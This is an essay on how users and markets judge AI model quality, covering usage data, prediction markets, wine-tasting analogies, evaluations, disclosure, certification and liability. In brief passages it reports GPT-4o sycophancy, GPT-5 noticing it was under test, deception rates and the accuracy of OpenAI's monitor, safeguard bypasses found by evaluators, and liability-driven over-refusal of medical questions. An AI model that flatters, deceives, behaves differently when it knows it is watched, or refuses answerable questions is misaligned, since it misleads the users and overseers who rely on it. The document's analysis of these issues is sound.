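Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. The marketplace doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps.

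### What ordinary users choose

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users could pick a reasoning model from a menu, but few did, even though these models do much better on hard questions. Just after the release of GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published usage figures, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. So on a typical day before GPT-5, about 93% of Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, did not use the strongest models their plan included. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) takes this as a sign that many people weren't getting the most out of AI.

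Most people had probably never compared the models, so the figures don't show that they saw no difference. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom thezvi quotes, had met a surprising number of people who were "stuck on GPT-4o" because the models' confusing names didn't tell them which was better. Others may have sensibly chosen not to use reasoning, which takes longer and adds little to a request for a birthday message. thezvi thought GPT-5 itself was not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o in everyday use.

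The increase after GPT-5's release is also weak evidence that users had learned to recognise a better model, because the software now made much of the choice for them. It shows how much power a company has when it sets the default. A subscriber who never opens the menu gets whatever quality the company selects, and she can't easily tell whether the company selected well. Mollick found that GPT-5 treated one of his test requests as easy about two-thirds of the time and as hard the rest.

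### A bet on the best model

On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, traders could bet on which company would have the "best AI model" at the end of August 2025. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's odds fell and Google's rose. The traders were betting on something narrower than the new model's abilities, so the change in odds was not necessarily a harsh verdict on those abilities.

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules of the bet, which attracted $7.5 million. The winner would be the company with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon New York time on 31 August, with style control switched off. A tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically, which gave Google an advantage over OpenAI.

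GPT-5 took first place on Arena's default leaderboard, which applies style control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the version with the most reasoning led in every category. thezvi pointed out that the betting market used the rankings without style control, and concluded that traders had expected GPT-5 to lead those too, so it had fallen short of expectations. Google won the bet, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*

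The traders correctly predicted how people would vote when formatting and length counted in a model's favour, but their odds contained little further information about which model was stronger. A prediction market can combine the knowledge of thousands of people, but they will use it to predict popularity if the bet depends on a popularity ranking. Because the odds were a forecast of the leaderboard, an investor who saw Google ahead on both might wrongly think she had two independent opinions.

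### Price and reputation instead of judgment

Arena's voters can tell some models apart, since they favoured the larger Llama model over the smaller one in nearly two-thirds of decisive votes. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in *GPT-5* that voters can't tell a good model from a great one, just as they can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. That goes too far as a claim about all models, but it is closer to the truth at the top of the leaderboard, where the gaps are tiny.

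Evidence from tastings supports the comparison with wine. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 tastings in which people didn't know the price. The tastings involved more than 500 people and bottles that cost from $1.65 to $150, according to *Do expensive wines taste better?* (2008), an article on the wine critic Jancis Robinson's website. On average, people enjoyed the expensive wines slightly less. The researchers' model predicts that people without wine training would rate a wine about four points lower on a 100-point scale than one that cost a tenth as much. Among people with training, there were signs that expensive wines did at least as well as cheap ones.

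The study shows that price is a poor guide to which wines a shopper will enjoy. It doesn't show that the tasters couldn't tell the wines apart, because they said how much they liked each one. Shoppers who use price as a guide do so because they can't taste the wine in the shop but can read the label.

What people read about an AI model affects what they think of it. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who had read a description of a stronger model rated the one they used as more intelligent, whichever model it really was. Price is not a good guide for people choosing a model either. Among 152 models on OpenRouter, benchmark performance alone accounted for only about 10% of the variation in price, and models with the same benchmark score could differ in price by a factor of up to 100. Different sellers also charged very different prices for the same open-weight model, and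 of the features that Demirer and colleagues examined, only speed was clearly related to the price.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that demand responded only weakly to price and concluded that many users willingly pay more for quality, capability or stability. That may well be true of firms that have tested the models they buy. But demand would respond just as weakly if buyers took a high price as a sign of quality. OpenRouter earns a percentage of each sale, so it has a reason to prefer the study's explanation.

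Reputation is a better guide to quality when buyers eventually find out how good the product was. If a company's models keep writing code that fails, programmers will notice and leave. When buyers never find out whether a chatbot's answers were right, the company can gain a reputation for accuracy because the chatbot is pleasant and fluent. A wine drinker misled in this way overpays for a bottle, but someone who trusts a chatbot about her medication can harm her health.

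### Do a few informed buyers protect the rest?

A market can work well even if some buyers are poorly informed. A shopper who never compares prices still benefits from neighbours who do, because the supermarket charges everyone the same. In a 1977 model by Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz, all shops charge the competitive price if enough customers know where the bargains are.

The invented example shows how this could work for quality. Suppose the company also sells its model to businesses, which spend $500 million a year on it and run their own tests, and 40% of that spending, or $200 million, would move to a rival that had the improvement. Adding the $120 million from observant subscribers brings the revenue at risk to $320 million, which is more than the improvement costs. The company now makes the improvement, and nine million subscribers who can't tell the difference get more accurate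 answers at no extra charge.

Software developers do seem to exert this kind of pressure. If a small advantage in capability can move a large share of spending on programming, a company has a strong reason to keep improving its models at programming. But some developers are less careful than this argument requires. One developer quoted by thezvi complained that the day after GPT-5 came out, everyone had simply replaced the old model's name with the new one in their products, when getting good results would take more work.

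Ordinary users benefit only if they receive the model that the businesses tested, and with GPT-5 they often didn't. OpenAI used the name for several models, and thezvi notes that the company has an incentive to send messages to the cheaper ones. As a rough guide to how much it might save, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that reasoning models cost buyers an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models, though the difference in running costs may be smaller because prices include profit. Wildeford adds that free users eventually drop to a "mini" version and may believe they are still using the best one. A business can order a specific version and test it, but a subscriber can learn little from its results if her messages go to a different model each time. If most of the $300 million in the example were the cost of running a more expensive model for ten million people,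 the company could save that money by giving the improved version only to businesses.

Even when everyone gets the same model, businesses may not test what matters to other users. A firm that uses a model to write code or sort invoices has no reason to check whether it flatters people who tell it about a family quarrel, because that flattery wouldn't show up in the firm's results.

Public criticism can sometimes get a company to fix a flaw that users wouldn't switch models over. After its GPT-4o update was criticized for flattering users, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, even though many people had liked the flattery. In early tests with real users, OpenAI found 69% less sycophancy in responses to free users and 75% less in responses to paying users than with GPT-4o. But a model that flattered people more subtly might have escaped criticism.

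### Safety when users can't judge it

Independent evaluators can find rare failures because they can run far more tests than any user. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one task in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If such a test cost $3 million, that would be 30 cents for each of ten million subscribers. No subscriber would pay for it alone, since everyone else could read the result for free, so the money has to come from governments, charities, insurers or the companies themselves. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, is a public record that saves users from having to test models themselves.

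Evaluators also look for faults that no customer would think of. Before GPT-5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around every layer of the model's protections against misuse, and OpenAI then began fixing the weaknesses. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had four weeks with the model and could read its reasoning. Some of that reasoning showed that the model had recognised that it was in a test and that METR was running it. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave worse in real use, so evaluators need tests that resemble real use, or records of it.

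Disclosure is cheaper, because the company already has the data. OpenAI reported signs of deception in the reasoning behind 2.1% of responses by GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. A user would need about 710 responses from each model to detect that difference, even if she recognised every deception. But the company decides what to measure and how. OpenAI's automated monitor caught 84% of the deceptive responses, and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, which thezvi considered too inaccurate for such a low rate. OpenAI also gave no figures for other companies' models in its announcement. Disclosure would help buyers more if all companies had to report the same measures, because a buyer could then compare them and would have reason to suspect a company that left one out.

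A certificate summarises such evidence in a form that buyers can look up before paying, which in effect turns a credence quality into a search quality. In the invented example, the accuracy improvement did not recover its costs because only one subscriber in ten could recognise it. If a trusted label raised that to three in ten, and half of them would switch for it, the company would protect $360 million in revenue and recover its costs without help from business customers. The label only works if people care about what it certifies, and someone who enjoys flattery may not be put off by a poor mark for sycophancy.

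Speed is a serious obstacle for certification. If a certifier took three months to examine a leading version of a model, that version would by then have lost half its share of revenue on OpenRouter. The company might also have changed the model's standing instructions or begun sending some messages to a different model. A useful certificate would therefore have to name the exact version and settings, and the certifier would need to keep testing the public service without identifying itself. A pass mark alone gives companies no reason to do better than the minimum, so it would be better to publish the failure rate as well. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it examines may also hesitate to fail them, unless someone else assigns it the work.

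Liability doesn't require buyers to judge safety in advance, because the company pays for harm after it happens. Suppose an agent's mistakes cause $100 million of damage a year, some of it to people who never bought the product, and a $50 million fix would prevent all of the mistakes. A company that has to pay for all the damage will make the fix. But if victims can trace only one mistake in ten to the agent, the company expects to pay $10 million and has no financial reason to spend $50 million. Liability therefore works best for harm that is rare but obvious, such as a deleted database, and does little about errors that nobody discovers.

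A court could make up for this by awarding ten times the damage in the cases that victims do prove, or a law could require companies to keep records of what their agents did, so victims can prove more cases. Heavy damages might also make companies too cautious. If a chatbot's maker must pay for every harmful medical answer but earns nothing extra from a helpful one, its safest course is to make the chatbot refuse medical questions, even those it would have answered correctly.
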